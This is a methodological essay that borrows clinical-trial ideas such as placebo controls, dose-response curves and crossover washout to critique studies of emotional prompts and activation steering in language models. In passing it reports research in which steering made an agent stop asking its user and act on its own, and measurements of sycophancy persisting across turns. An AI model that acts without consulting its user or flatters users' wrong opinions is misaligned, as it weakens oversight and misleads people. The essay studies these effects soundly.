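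Psychotherapy researchers have had a similar argument for decades. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* (Blease, 2018) describes the position of Kirsch, Wampold and Kelley, who say that a placebo effect in medicine is one that doesn't come from the treatment's physical properties. They conclude that all of psychotherapy's effects are placebo effects, because none come from physical properties, and that trying to control for them makes no sense.

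Blease replies that they have the wrong definition. In a trial, a placebo is a control that imitates the treatment except for the factor that is supposed to work. A sugar pill is one example, but the right control depends on the treatment. Psychotherapy can have a placebo in principle, even if it is very hard to design. Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018), in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, call the ideal placebo "bespoke". They report that psychotherapy has a smaller advantage over controls when the controls match it in features such as the number and length of sessions and the therapist's training.

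Blease's definition suits prompts well because it allows a control sentence to have effects, as long as they match the treatment's effects apart from those of the ingredient under test. Researchers must therefore say what that ingredient is, which depends on their theory. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum distinguished a treatment's characteristic factors, which produce the benefit according to the theory, from its incidental ones. Enck and Zipfel (2019), in *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, note that the frequency and intensity of contact with a therapist, which count as nonspecific in a drug trial, can have specific effects in psychotherapy. Similarly, the implied request for care in the career sentence is something to control for when studying emotion, but it is the active ingredient for someone who thinks the sentence works by making the model more careful.

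A control that leaves out the wrong things, or too few of them, can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Depressed patients on waiting lists improve less than patients who receive usual care, according to *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, perhaps because they put off trying to change until their treatment starts. Comparing a therapy with a waiting list therefore makes the therapy look better. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* reports that, in school programs for students targeted for help with anxiety or depression, a "non-specific" supportive control had an effect of its own relative to a control that provided only attention. Using the supportive control as the placebo would make a therapy look worse.

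Mai and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used activation steering, which changed Llama's internal states directly, instead of adding a reminder. Steering in the direction associated with the reminder raised choices of the less-described group from 17% to 35%. Steering equally strongly in a random direction gave 15%, for an apparent effect of 20 points. But when they picked ten internal features at random and shifted each one as the reminder had, the figure was 29%. The remaining difference of six points is well within chance for about 100 answers per arm. This second control probably contained some of the active ingredient.

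### Many harmless edits instead of one placebo

A better response to the skeptic is to stop looking for one inert text and compare the treatment with many harmless edits. Suppose that an emotional sentence raises accuracy by two points, and that a researcher also tests 99 edits with no emotional content. If eight of them raise accuracy by at least two points, the chance of a result this high for an ordinary edit is about

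(1 + 8) ÷ (1 + 99) = 9%.

Each of the 99 edits may help or hurt the model. They don't have to be inert, because the comparison tests whether the emotional sentence has an unusual effect compared with edits in general.

Yang and colleagues did a simpler version of this, matching one paraphrase to each prompt and averaging over all the prompts. They suggest defining a full range of acceptable edits as a next step. They also point out that paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning make the baseline larger, so a real effect is harder to detect. A nonsignificant result then means only that the treatment was indistinguishable from the edits, and it may still have had an effect.

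Using many edits doesn't help if they all have the same bias. If one language model writes every paraphrase and tends to make the text clearer or more formal, the average will include the effect of that change. Some evidence suggests that paraphrases can have systematic effects. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of race and pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, paraphrasing significantly shifted the average probability of denying treatment in all 28 of their comparisons, and in 18 of them after correction for multiple tests. Rewordings that only added random variation would rarely do that. Using several human and machine writers would make a shared bias less likely.

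Even when a treatment clearly exceeds the baseline, its effect may come from something other than the intended ingredient. Colorful language changed the smaller Llama model's medical decisions more than matched paraphrases did, but it included exclamations, intensifiers and a more informal style. Many of the colorful versions were also so long that GPT-5.2 couldn't produce a paraphrase that changed as many tokens, so the matching was imperfect. The model could have been responding to apparent distress, the punctuation or the extra length.

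Psychotherapists investigate such questions with dismantling studies, which compare a full therapy with a version that lacks one component. Meta-analyses that Locher and colleagues cite have found little evidence that the full versions work better by the end of treatment. Researchers can dismantle a prompt by removing the exclamation marks, then the intensifiers, then the statements of feeling, and running every version on the same questions. This is much cheaper than another trial with patients, but the features may work only in combination. If "I'm really worried!" changes a decision and "I'm worried." doesn't, either the intensifier or the exclamation mark could be responsible, or the decision may change only when both are present.

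## Dose-response studies of prompts and of steering

A dose-response study varies the amount of an ingredient in a prompt, whereas a dismantling study removes the ingredient to see whether the effect goes away. In a two-arm comparison, a useless treatment comes out ahead half the time. With five doses, it would produce a steadily rising curve less than 1% of the time, because the results can come out in 120 different orders, only one of which rises at every step.

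The shape of the curve also shows whether an effect reverses at higher doses. Suppose a little emotion in a prompt helps a model and a lot hurts it. If one team tests only a mild sentence and another tests only a desperate one, they will publish opposite results that are both correct. A single study with several doses would find both the rise and the fall.

### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists usually describe a curve that rises and then levels off with the Emax model, a form of the Hill equation:

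E(D) = E₀ + Emax × Dʰ ÷ (ED50ʰ + Dʰ)

Here D is the dose, E₀ is the outcome at zero dose, and Emax is the largest change that the treatment can produce. ED50 is the dose that produces half of that change, and h sets how steeply the curve climbs. A treatment with a low ED50 has high potency, meaning that it works at small doses. Efficacy is the size of the maximum effect, Emax. (Drug regulators also use "efficacy" more loosely, for whether a drug works at all.)

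Suppose two treatments raise a model's accuracy, both with h = 1. Treatment A adds at most 20 points and has an ED50 of 1, while treatment B adds at most 40 points and has an ED50 of 4.

| Dose | Gain from A (points) | Gain from B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

A is more potent and B has greater efficacy. Comparing them only at dose 1 would favor A, only at dose 2 would show no difference, and only at dose 4 would favor B. Estimating the formula's four unknowns takes at least four doses, preferably with some on each side of the ED50. The formula can't describe a curve that falls again at high doses.

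### What counts as more of a text

Because text has no natural unit of dose, a researcher has to choose something to increase, and each choice changes something else as well.

| What the researcher increases | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity words | "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" | The wording, by steps of unknown size |
| Repetitions | The same sentence once, twice, three times | Length, oddity and the distance between other parts of the prompt |
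| Number of different sentences | One emotional sentence, then two, then three | Length, and which sentences the prompt contains |
| Length | A sentence, a paragraph, a page of distress | The amount of detail and the number of topics |
| Steering strength | A direction added at strength 1, 2, 3 | The coherence of the output, and anything else mixed into the direction |

"Sad", "very sad" and "extremely sad" can be ranked by intensity, but nobody knows whether the second step is as large as the first. A researcher can test whether the outcome rises with each step, but an ED50 would be meaningless because a dose halfway between "very" and "extremely" doesn't correspond to any amount. Repetitions can be counted, but three statements of sadness don't necessarily express three times as much sadness as one.

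### Stronger words and more sentences

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found small average effects of emotional prefixes, and also varied the intensity of the prefixes. The researchers put "I am sad", "I am very sad" or "I am extremely sad" before medical questions from MedQA, and did the same for five other emotions. At every intensity, accuracy stayed close to the score with no prefix. For some combinations of model and emotion, accuracy fell slightly as the wording got stronger, while for others it stayed flat or recovered.

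There were 18 combinations (six emotions and three models). The three scores for each combination can come out in six orders, so by chance about three of the 18 combinations would fall steadily and three would rise steadily. A few mild declines are therefore weak evidence of a dose effect. The test was also unlikely to detect one, because MedQA was one of the two benchmarks on which emotional prefixes made the least difference, and even "I am extremely sad" is milder than some of the prefixes in the main experiment. A similar series on questions about social situations, where the prefixes had larger effects, would have been more informative.

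In 2023, Li and colleagues increased the number of sentences instead. They gave ChatGPT combinations of two or three of their emotional sentences on seven tasks and concluded that more sentences generally improve performance. Averaging their scores over the seven tasks gives a different picture:

| Sentences added to the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| One (average of all eleven) | 74% |
| Two, neither asking for a confidence score | 70% |
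| Two, at least one asking for a confidence score | 75% |
| Three, at least one asking for a confidence score | 75% |

The scores don't rise steadily with the number of sentences. Every three-sentence prompt included a request for the model to rate its confidence, but only five of the eleven two-sentence prompts did. Among prompts with that request, going from two sentences to three made no difference. The apparent benefit of a larger dose of emotion could therefore come from the confidence request, which is not emotional.

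### An adjustable rewriter

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite math problems in an emotional style without changing the quantities. A training setting acted somewhat like an adjustable dose, controlling how strongly the training prioritized the target emotion over fluency and accuracy. People rated the emotional intensity of the rewritten problems and checked whether the mathematics was still the same.

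| Setting | Intensity (1–10) | Problems with the mathematics intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 100% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 98% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 83% |
| 400 | 8.1 | 38% |

Raising the setting 200-fold, from 0.02 to 4, did not make the problems any more emotional. They became more emotional only at settings that also damaged them.

Dokme and colleagues report that among rewrites that kept the mathematics intact, the accuracy loss grew from 2.8 to 17.5 points as the setting increased. This is the largest dose effect in any of these studies of emotional text, but it has at least two explanations besides emotion. A rewrite can preserve every number and still be harder to follow. Also, the problems whose mathematics stayed intact at a high setting may differ from those at a low one, so the doses may cover different questions.

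For this reason, the researchers chose low settings for their main tests. At those settings, emotional rewriting lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points across eighteen models, and converting the problems back to a neutral style recovered most of the loss. Unemotional paraphrases caused no such loss. This is reasonably good evidence that emotional style affects accuracy at one dose. A series of equally forceful rewrites in an unemotional style, such as legal prose, would show whether emotion contributes to the larger losses at higher settings.

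### Repetition in small models

The clearest rising dose-response curve for prompts comes from very small models. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 of them on transcripts of adults talking to young children. The largest had about 33 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with billions in commonly used models. A typical prompt introduced a ball and a cup, named the ball up to three more times, and ended with "this is a". Cacioli measured how probable "ball" was as the next word compared with "cup".

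The comparison shifted toward the repeated noun in all nine combinations of model size and training length. On average, each extra mention multiplied the ratio of the two probabilities by between 1.8 and 3.2. Cacioli had also predicted in advance that more than half of the 25 test cases in each combination would rise at every step. Eight combinations met that standard, and the largest models with the longest training fell just short, at 12 of 25. Four scores can come out in 24 orders, so chance would produce about one such case in 25, and 12 is still a strong result. The curves for the longest-trained models also flattened as repetitions increased, as expected under the Emax model.

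Any effect of prompt length that applies equally to both nouns cancels out, because they are in the same prompt. But each extra mention of the ball also pushes the only mention of the cup further from the blank, and the effect of that distance remains. A matched series of prompts that repeated an irrelevant sentence would show how large the distance effect is.

Cacioli's dose has a natural unit, the number of repetitions, because the study tested repetition itself. If a researcher repeats "I am sad" three times and the model's answers change, the dose-response curve supports a claim about repeating the sentence. The researcher would need more evidence to make a claim about greater sadness.

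### Gratitude by prompt and by steering

The dose in activation steering is a number, the strength at which the researcher adds a direction to the model's internal states. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) compared steering with a prompt meant to produce the same state.

Fan used Llama 3.1 8B to simulate 100 people, each described in a profile of about 2,000 words. In some arms, the model wrote about either a time when the person felt grateful or the person's morning routine, then answered survey questions as that person. In others, it answered the questions without writing first, while Fan added a gratitude direction at one of four strengths. Fan calculated this direction from the difference between the model's internal states on about 250 human texts about gratitude and on about 250 about morning routines. Another arm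 steered the model in the opposite direction, and another used neither writing nor steering. Every simulated person went through every arm.

The survey began with a manipulation check, which asked how grateful, thankful and appreciative the person felt. It then asked about elevation (feeling moved or uplifted, for example), which is closely related to gratitude, and about concern for people affected by tariffs, which is only distantly related.

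| Arm | Gratitude (1–7) | Elevation (1–7) | Concern (1–7) | Readable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing about a morning routine | 3.75 | 3.12 | 6.49 | 100% |
| Writing about gratitude | 4.85 | 3.70 | 6.51 | 100% |
| Opposite direction, strength 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.62 | 5.89 | 100% |
| No writing, strength 0 | 3.85 | 3.51 | 6.07 | 100% |
| Gratitude direction, 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 6.33 | 100% |
| Gratitude direction, 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 6.25 | 100% |
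| Gratitude direction, 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 6.61 | 97% |
| Gratitude direction, 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 6.56 | 72% |

Reported gratitude rose with each increase in steering strength and matched the effect of the real writing task at a strength of about 2.7. At that strength, linear interpolation puts elevation at about 4.8, more than a full point above its level after real writing, so the two treatments weren't interchangeable.

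At a steering strength of 1.8, elevation matched its level in the real task, though gratitude had barely changed. Skipping the writing task contributed more to this match than steering did. It raised elevation from 3.12 to 3.51, while steering added only about 0.2 points. Fan could separate the two effects only because the experiment included a zero-strength arm.

The second half of the study concerned lack of control. The model either wrote about an event that the person could or couldn't control, or skipped the writing and was steered with a lack-of-control direction. Even the weakest steering lowered the reported sense of control to 3.14, below the 3.90 that followed the writing task, so no tested strength matched it. Skipping the writing also raised fatigue from 2.21 to 2.65, the same increase as writing about an uncontrollable event. Most of the fatigue questions were about recalling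 and describing an event, which the model hadn't done when it skipped the writing.

The opposite-direction arm tested whether any push of that size would change the answers. In the gratitude half, pushing the opposite way had no reliable effect on any measure, which is evidence against a general disturbance having caused the rise. In the other half, pushing the opposite way made the simulated people feel more in control, as intended, but also lowered their desire for predictability by about half a point. The real writing task had no reliable effect on desire for predictability.

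It is also unclear whether the direction represents gratitude, because texts about gratitude and texts about brushing one's teeth differ in topic as well as emotion. A simple program could tell them apart perfectly from vocabulary alone. Steering may therefore have made words such as "grateful" more prominent without producing anything like a state of gratitude. A direction calculated from grateful and resentful texts about the same events would isolate the emotion better.

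At the highest strength, only 72% of the gratitude outputs and 77% of the lack-of-control outputs were readable. The table's gratitude average of 6.19 includes only the readable outputs. If the unreadable ones were all given the lowest or highest possible score, the average would be 4.7 or 6.4. Results at strengths that make many outputs unreadable show little about gratitude.

### The usable range

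Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, shows what happens beyond that point. Yap steered a model that was working as an agent, meaning that it could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user a question. The results for an "autonomy" direction over 50 scenarios were:

| Strength | Questions to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Scenarios with neither |
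|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

The number of tool calls other than questions to the user follows an inverted U, peaking around strengths 2 and 3 and then dropping to zero. Yap borrows a medical term, the therapeutic window, for the range between a dose too weak to matter and one that causes collapse. A researcher who counted only questions to the user would have missed the collapse and rated the agent most independent at strength 5, when it was doing nothing.

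The window differed between directions. For "deference", steering only while the model processed the prompt had a weak effect at strength 1 and a large one at strength 2. At strength 3, 84% of scenarios had no tool call. For "tool use", 58% of scenarios had no tool call at strength 2, compared with 38% without steering, but strength 3 produced about four calls per scenario, nearly all of them web searches. With 50 scenarios per condition, the exact shapes of the dose-response curves are uncertain.

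The labels on Yap's steering directions were less reliable than their dose-response curves. Yap built directions for five traits, and all five mainly made the model act instead of asking. None had its largest effect on the trait it was supposed to control. A researcher can precisely set the strength of a direction labeled "persistence", but this apparently doesn't set the dose of persistence.

### Comparing doses across settings

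Researchers usually choose a steering strength in ordinary chat and may then use it in an agent. They often compare the two settings by dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at one strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole dose-response curves in both settings and found that this ratio depends on the strength. In all five cases that Pinto could score, steering looked stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others. For one model the ratio ranged from 3.9 to 0.6. Comparing two treatments at a single dose has the same problem.

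The curves differed mainly in potency. With one Gemma model, the agent reached half its maximum response at 62% of the strength that chat required. With one Llama model, the agent needed about 21% more strength than chat. The fitted maximum responses were nearly identical in the two settings, but Pinto doesn't conclude that efficacy was equal, because a fitted maximum doesn't show how much of the effect can be reached while the output is still coherent.

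Strengths can't be compared directly between models either, since the highest strength used in Pinto's study ranged from 13 to 4,096 depending on the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, express strength as a fraction of the typical size of the model's internal activity at the same layer. This makes comparison easier, but equal fractions can still have unequal effects.

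One of Pinto's cases shows how curve fitting can go wrong. The agent's response rose almost to its maximum at strength 30 and fell to zero at 43, after the output had become incoherent. The fitted formula, which doesn't allow for a rise and fall, put the midpoint at 37. Since the midpoint in chat was about 17, steering seemed much less potent in the agent. Finding where the response crossed the halfway mark made steering seem more potent in the agent instead. Pinto excluded the case, which had produced the largest increase in the study.

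### A stated dose of Tylenol

A prompt can also mention a quantity with real units. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied the number from safe to dangerous. They measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity along directions for different emotions just before it began its reply. They had calculated these directions from short stories about characters with those emotions. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell as the dose became life-threatening. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) reports that changing the numbers in a prompt has a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

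The test avoids the main problem with intensity words because the Tylenol sentence contains no emotion words and only the number changes. Less than three weeks earlier, Keeman (2026) had objected in *Whether, Not Which* that studies of emotion inside language models used texts with explicit emotion words, so the models might simply be detecting a word such as "devastated".

Larger numbers in a prompt might raise the reading regardless of what they refer to. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, therefore added a control in which the user had walked 1,000 to 9,000 steps, the same numbers as their Tylenol doses in milligrams. They also tested ibuprofen and cough syrup. In three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the plotted internal features rose with the dose of all three drugs but stayed nearly flat as the number of steps increased.

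This is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers chose the features. From 1,036 features, they plotted the two in each model that rose most with the drugs after subtracting the change for steps, so a flat line for steps is partly a result of that choice. They plotted one random direction for comparison, but the best two of 1,036 random directions would have been a fairer control. They could have chosen a feature in advance, such as the direction in their collection that runs from fear to calm. They could also have selected features using ibuprofen and cough syrup, then tested them on Tylenol.

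Comparing where the rise occurs for different substances would be a sharper test of whether a feature tracks danger or the size of the number. The usual adult limit for Tylenol is 4,000 mg a day, and other substances become dangerous at very different amounts. If the feature tracks danger, its ED50 should change with the toxicity of the substance, whereas if it tracks the size of the number, its ED50 should stay about the same.

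Even a perfect curve of this kind would link the stated dose only to the model's internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether that internal activity changes behavior. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and scored its preferences with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Adding a "blissful" direction while the model processed some of the activities raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding a "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. The experiment used only one steering strength, so it does not show how the effect varies with strength.

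### When a rising curve identifies the cause

If every arm of a prompt experiment gets the same questions, a large enough two-arm comparison can already show that the added text changed the outcome. A rising dose-response curve can help show which part of the text was responsible, but only if nothing else increases with the dose.

When the doses are intensity words, a smooth dose-response curve may show only that the model understands the words, rather than any emotional influence. If a model rates a "sad" user's sadness at 5 out of 10 and an "extremely sad" user's at 9, it has used the meaning of "extremely". The same is true if a prompt tells the model to be extremely sad and it then reports its own sadness. In both cases, the outcome nearly restates the dose. An effect on something the prompt doesn't mention, such as accuracy on medical questions, would be more informative.

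Even then, the intensifier might be responsible, and a second series of prompts can test this. Suppose that accuracy changes as follows:

| Wording | "Sad" series | "Tall" series |
|---|---|---|
| "I am ..." | 79% | 79% |
| "I am very ..." | 77% | 78% |
| "I am extremely ..." | 75% | 77% |

The sad series falls by 4 points and the tall series by 2. Half of the decline in the sad series would therefore occur with any intensified statement about the user, and only the other half is evidence that sadness has an effect. The step counts in the Tylenol test serve the same purpose as the tall series. The equivalent for steering is a set of random directions at the same strengths, and Pinto used at least five in each case.

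A curve that doesn't rise steadily can still reflect a real effect. Accuracy may already be near 100% at the lowest dose, or a high dose may break the model's output. In Yap's study, requiring a steady rise up to strength 5 would have ruled out the autonomy effect, which was the strongest.

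## Carry-over, washout and crossover designs

In the gratitude study, Fan put every simulated person through every arm, which with real people would be a crossover trial. Each participant in a crossover serves as their own control, so differences between people don't affect the comparison and the trial needs fewer patients than one with separate groups. The drawback is carry-over from one treatment to the next.

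### What carry-over does to the estimate

The simplest crossover has two treatments and two periods. Half the patients, chosen at random, take A and then B, and the other half take B and then A. Suppose A is a painkiller that lowers pain by 20 points on a 100-point scale, B is a placebo, and half of the painkiller's effect lasts into the next period.

| | Relief in period 1 (points) | Relief in period 2 (points) |
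|---|---|---|
| Patients who take A, then B | 20 | 10 |
| Patients who take B, then A | 0 | 20 |
| Painkiller minus placebo | 20 | 10 |

Averaging the two periods gives 15 points, which is a quarter too low. In general, if the true effect is the same in both periods and the periods have equal weight,

estimate = true effect − ½ × (carry-over from A − carry-over from B)

so the error disappears only if both treatments leave the same amount behind. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, use the example of people who solve problems once in silence and once with music. Practice makes everyone better the second time. Giving half the people each order cancels this out, because practice helps whichever condition comes second. It doesn't cancel the bias if music leaves people distracted during the silent task while silence leaves nothing behind, and researchers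 can't check for this in advance.

They can't fully check afterwards either. Jiang and Ding (2026) prove in *Principled analysis of crossover designs* that with only the orders AB and BA, no unbiased linear estimate of the carry-over exists. In the painkiller example, the drop from 20 points to 10 could come from leftover painkiller or from a drug that works less well in the second period. Adding patients who take AA or BB solves the problem. Patients on AB and BB both take the placebo in period 2 and differ only in what they took in period 1, so any difference in their period 2 results is carry-over.

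The usual precaution is a washout between treatments, but Jiang and Ding warn that even a long one may fail if exposure accumulates, the response is delayed or participants learn something.

### A new window as a washout

The equivalent of a washout for a language model is to remove the earlier text from its context window. Waiting has no effect, because the same text is still there a week later. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, explain that removing the text works because, unless someone intervenes inside the model, its reply depends on its weights (the numbers fixed by training), the context and a random draw. If the weights stay the same and the new conversation contains nothing from the old one, the first treatment cannot affect the second measurement.

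A prompt experiment can therefore compare arms on the same questions, as a crossover does, without carry-over. The researcher runs each question through every arm, using a new context window each time, so every arm is in effect a first period. Only the timing of the calls still matters, and running the arms in random order keeps it from systematically favoring one arm.

A new window is only a near-complete washout, because some things survive it:

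| What survives | How it could carry a treatment over | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stored across sessions | A chatbot saves a note about a distressing story and reads it in the next chat | Switch memory off |
| Files left by an agent | An agent writes "user is upset, double-check everything" in its notes and opens them on the next run | Restore the same set of files before every run |
| Changes by the provider | New weights or a new system prompt arrive between one arm and the next | Use a dated model version, mix the arms in time and rerun the control at the end |

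Schulz and Scheuber call a state "in-context" if it disappears in a fresh conversation and "lasting" if it persists because it is stored in the weights. A prompt can produce only in-context states. A model that seems to stay upset after a distressing story either still has the story in its context or is reading notes about it.

### GPT-4's anxiety score

The best-known experiment on how distressing stories affect a model is easy to misread for this reason. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (March 2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire with 20 statements, such as "I am tense". Each is rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. In some arms, they put a first-person account of a traumatic event before each statement, and in others they followed the account with a mindfulness exercise. They used five accounts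 and five exercises, each about 300 words long.

| Text before each statement | Average score | What the score would mean in a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | High anxiety |
| Traumatic story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | On the border between moderate and high |

(The 44.4 is slightly uncertain. The 25 scores printed for the combinations of story and exercise average 45.3. The printed averages fit a different set of scores for one exercise, about a sunset, and two of those scores differ from the printed ones by 14 and 16 points.)

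Ben-Zion and colleagues concluded that the exercises reduced GPT-4's reported anxiety, but not to baseline. GPT-4 received each statement in a separate call, and every call in the third arm contained the whole story, the whole exercise and one statement. The remaining 13.6 points are the difference between a prompt with both texts and a prompt with neither, so they can't be a state that outlasted its cause, like the distress a patient might still feel after therapy. Removing both texts and asking again would have repeated the baseline arm, and the score would have returned to about 30.8.

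Other evidence suggests that text in a model's context can account for what looks like a persisting state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) examined models' reports about states that researchers had injected into them. In about 99% or more of trials, the models chose the same answer when researchers re-applied the state as they did from the text alone.

Ben-Zion and colleagues did include neutral texts, replacing the story with a passage about two-chamber legislatures and the exercise with part of a vacuum cleaner manual. The paper gives only the direction of the results, and the numbers are in an online repository. The legislature passage produced lower scores than any of the stories, and the manual lowered the score less than any of the exercises. These controls make it unlikely that just any 300-word text would have had the same effects as the stories and exercises.

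The study also tested only one model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. It used temperature 0, so the repeated runs mostly show how much the order of the answer options mattered. The outcome is a self-report on a published questionnaire that the model may recognize. The researchers call "anxiety" a metaphor for these scores, but they suggest that relaxation texts could reduce biased behavior, which they didn't measure.

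### The missing arms

The story always came before the exercise, as if everyone in Ho and Min's example had worked in silence first and with music second. A few more arms would help explain the fall from 67.8 to 44.4:

| New arm | Compare with | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, then story | Story, then exercise | Whether the most recent text dominates |
| Exercise alone | No text | Whether the exercise lowers scores when there is nothing to relieve |
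| Story, then 100, 300 or 1,000 words of neutral filler | Story alone | Whether distance from the story is enough to lower the score |
| Story, then 300 words of neutral filler | Story, then exercise | Whether the exercise does more than filler of the same length |

If the reversed order also scored about 44, the score would seem to reflect both texts regardless of order. If it scored about 68, the "relief" would depend on the exercise coming last. This comparison is meant to measure the effect of the sequence, which Ho and Min accept as a legitimate question, and doesn't estimate what either text does alone.

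The result of the exercise-alone arm is easy to misread because the score can't go below 20. After the stories, the exercises lowered the score from 67.8 by about 23 points, which is 49% of the distance to that minimum. From the baseline of 30.8, a fall of 49% of the distance would be only about 5 points, to 25.5. A researcher who expected another 23-point fall would wrongly conclude that the exercises work only on an "anxious" model.

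The filler should cover several subjects at each length, because any one neutral text might itself affect the score. If the score fell from 67.8 to 60 after 300 words of filler and to 52 after 1,000, about 8 of the 23 points credited to the exercises would come from putting any text between the story and the question.

Schulz and Scheuber repeated the original experiment on four newer models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Scores rose after the stories and fell after the exercises in all four. The vacuum cleaner manual had also lowered scores in the original experiment, but it did not in the newer models, so distance alone is a poor explanation for the effect in them.

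The main finding therefore replicates, but how to interpret it is still unclear. Schulz and Scheuber also asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the texts. The predictions matched the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall, but not the scores for each combination of texts. A model that continues the text the way human writing would suggest could produce the same results as a model with something like anxiety, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish between them.

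A larger study by Wekenborg and colleagues came closer to including the missing arms. They used text prompts to induce seven states, including fear, anger and sadness, in six models, then tried to reduce these states with mindfulness techniques such as a breathing exercise (TU Dresden, 2026). According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, a neutral condition reduced these states much less than mindfulness did, and sadness, anger and disgust stayed above baseline even after the exercise.

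Schulz and Scheuber also report that the mindfulness text alone cut ratings by more than half in models where the researchers hadn't induced any state. At least part of the apparent relief could therefore come from the text lowering ratings regardless of what the model had read before. A drug trialist would have the same suspicion about a sedative that halved anxiety scores in people who hadn't been made anxious.

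### Carry-over inside a conversation

Researchers who want to study a whole conversation can't start a new conversation before every question. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model's behavior on one turn predicts its behavior on the next. They tested three open models, running 100 simulated conversations for each model and question set, and recorded whether each reply contained a false answer, a refusal or sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion).

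They summarized the results in a two-by-two table of probabilities, called a transition matrix. Its trace is the chance that a behavior repeats after it occurs plus the chance that it stays absent after being absent. If earlier replies make no difference and the model refuses 70% of the time, these chances are 0.7 and 0.3, and the trace is 1. A trace above 1 means the behavior tends to persist.

| Behavior | Question set | Chance of repeating | Chance of staying absent | Trace |
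|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| False answers | TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| Sycophancy | User unsure but right | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Sycophancy | User confident but wrong | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

Some traces differ from the sum by 0.01 because of rounding. The mean is 1.31. Simhi and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the four sets without refusals, and the models averaged 1.11 and 1.13, respectively.

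The trace also determines how fast the influence of a reply fades, if each reply depends only on the one before it. Let a be the chance of a refusal after a refusal, and b the chance of a refusal after an answer. The trace is a + (1 − b), so

trace − 1 = a − b.

If the chance of a refusal on this turn is p, the chance on the next turn is

a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p.

Now take two conversations that are identical except that the model refused in the first and answered in the second. The gap between their chances of refusal starts at 1, and each turn multiplies it by a − b. After k turns,

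remaining influence = (trace − 1)ᵏ.

With a trace of 1.31, an earlier reply's influence is 0.31 after one turn, 0.10 after two and 0.03 after three, so by this measure three or four turns would wash out most of it. For refusals on Do-Not-Answer, with a trace of 1.59, the figures are 0.59, 0.35 and 0.21, so a gap that suits one behavior may be too short for another. The influence could fade more slowly than the formula implies, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back still had some predictive value.

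### When similar questions look like carry-over

A trace above 1 doesn't prove that one reply influenced the next. Suppose that half of the conversations are about weapons, and the model refuses 90% of the questions in them. The other half are about medicines, and it refuses 30%. Within each conversation, every reply is independent of the others. Pooling the conversations gives

chance of a refusal after a refusal = (0.9² + 0.3²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

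chance of an answer after an answer = (0.1² + 0.7²) ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.625

and a trace of 1.375, which is higher than the study's average, without any carry-over at all. A refusal simply makes it more likely that the conversation is about weapons.

This is a real concern because Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. When they shuffled the questions, the mean trace fell to 1.06. They take this as evidence that a change of topic weakens carry-over, but the trace would also fall if most of the persistence had come from neighboring questions being equally hard or equally dangerous.

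The speed of fading helps somewhat to tell these apart. In the weapons example, a refusal predicts another refusal ten turns later just as well as on the next turn. Simhi and colleagues found a sharp drop after the first turn, so fixed differences between conversations can't be the whole explanation. But their conversations moved from each question to the most similar remaining one, so questions further apart would be less alike, which could also contribute to the drop.

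They also compared replies to the same question after different earlier replies, using Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller pool of questions. This is better evidence because question difficulty can't explain the difference. The percentages they report correspond to an average trace of about 1.10, and only 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer. Some carry-over seems to remain, but much less than in the headline figure. The earlier parts of the conversations could still differ in ways other than the previous reply.

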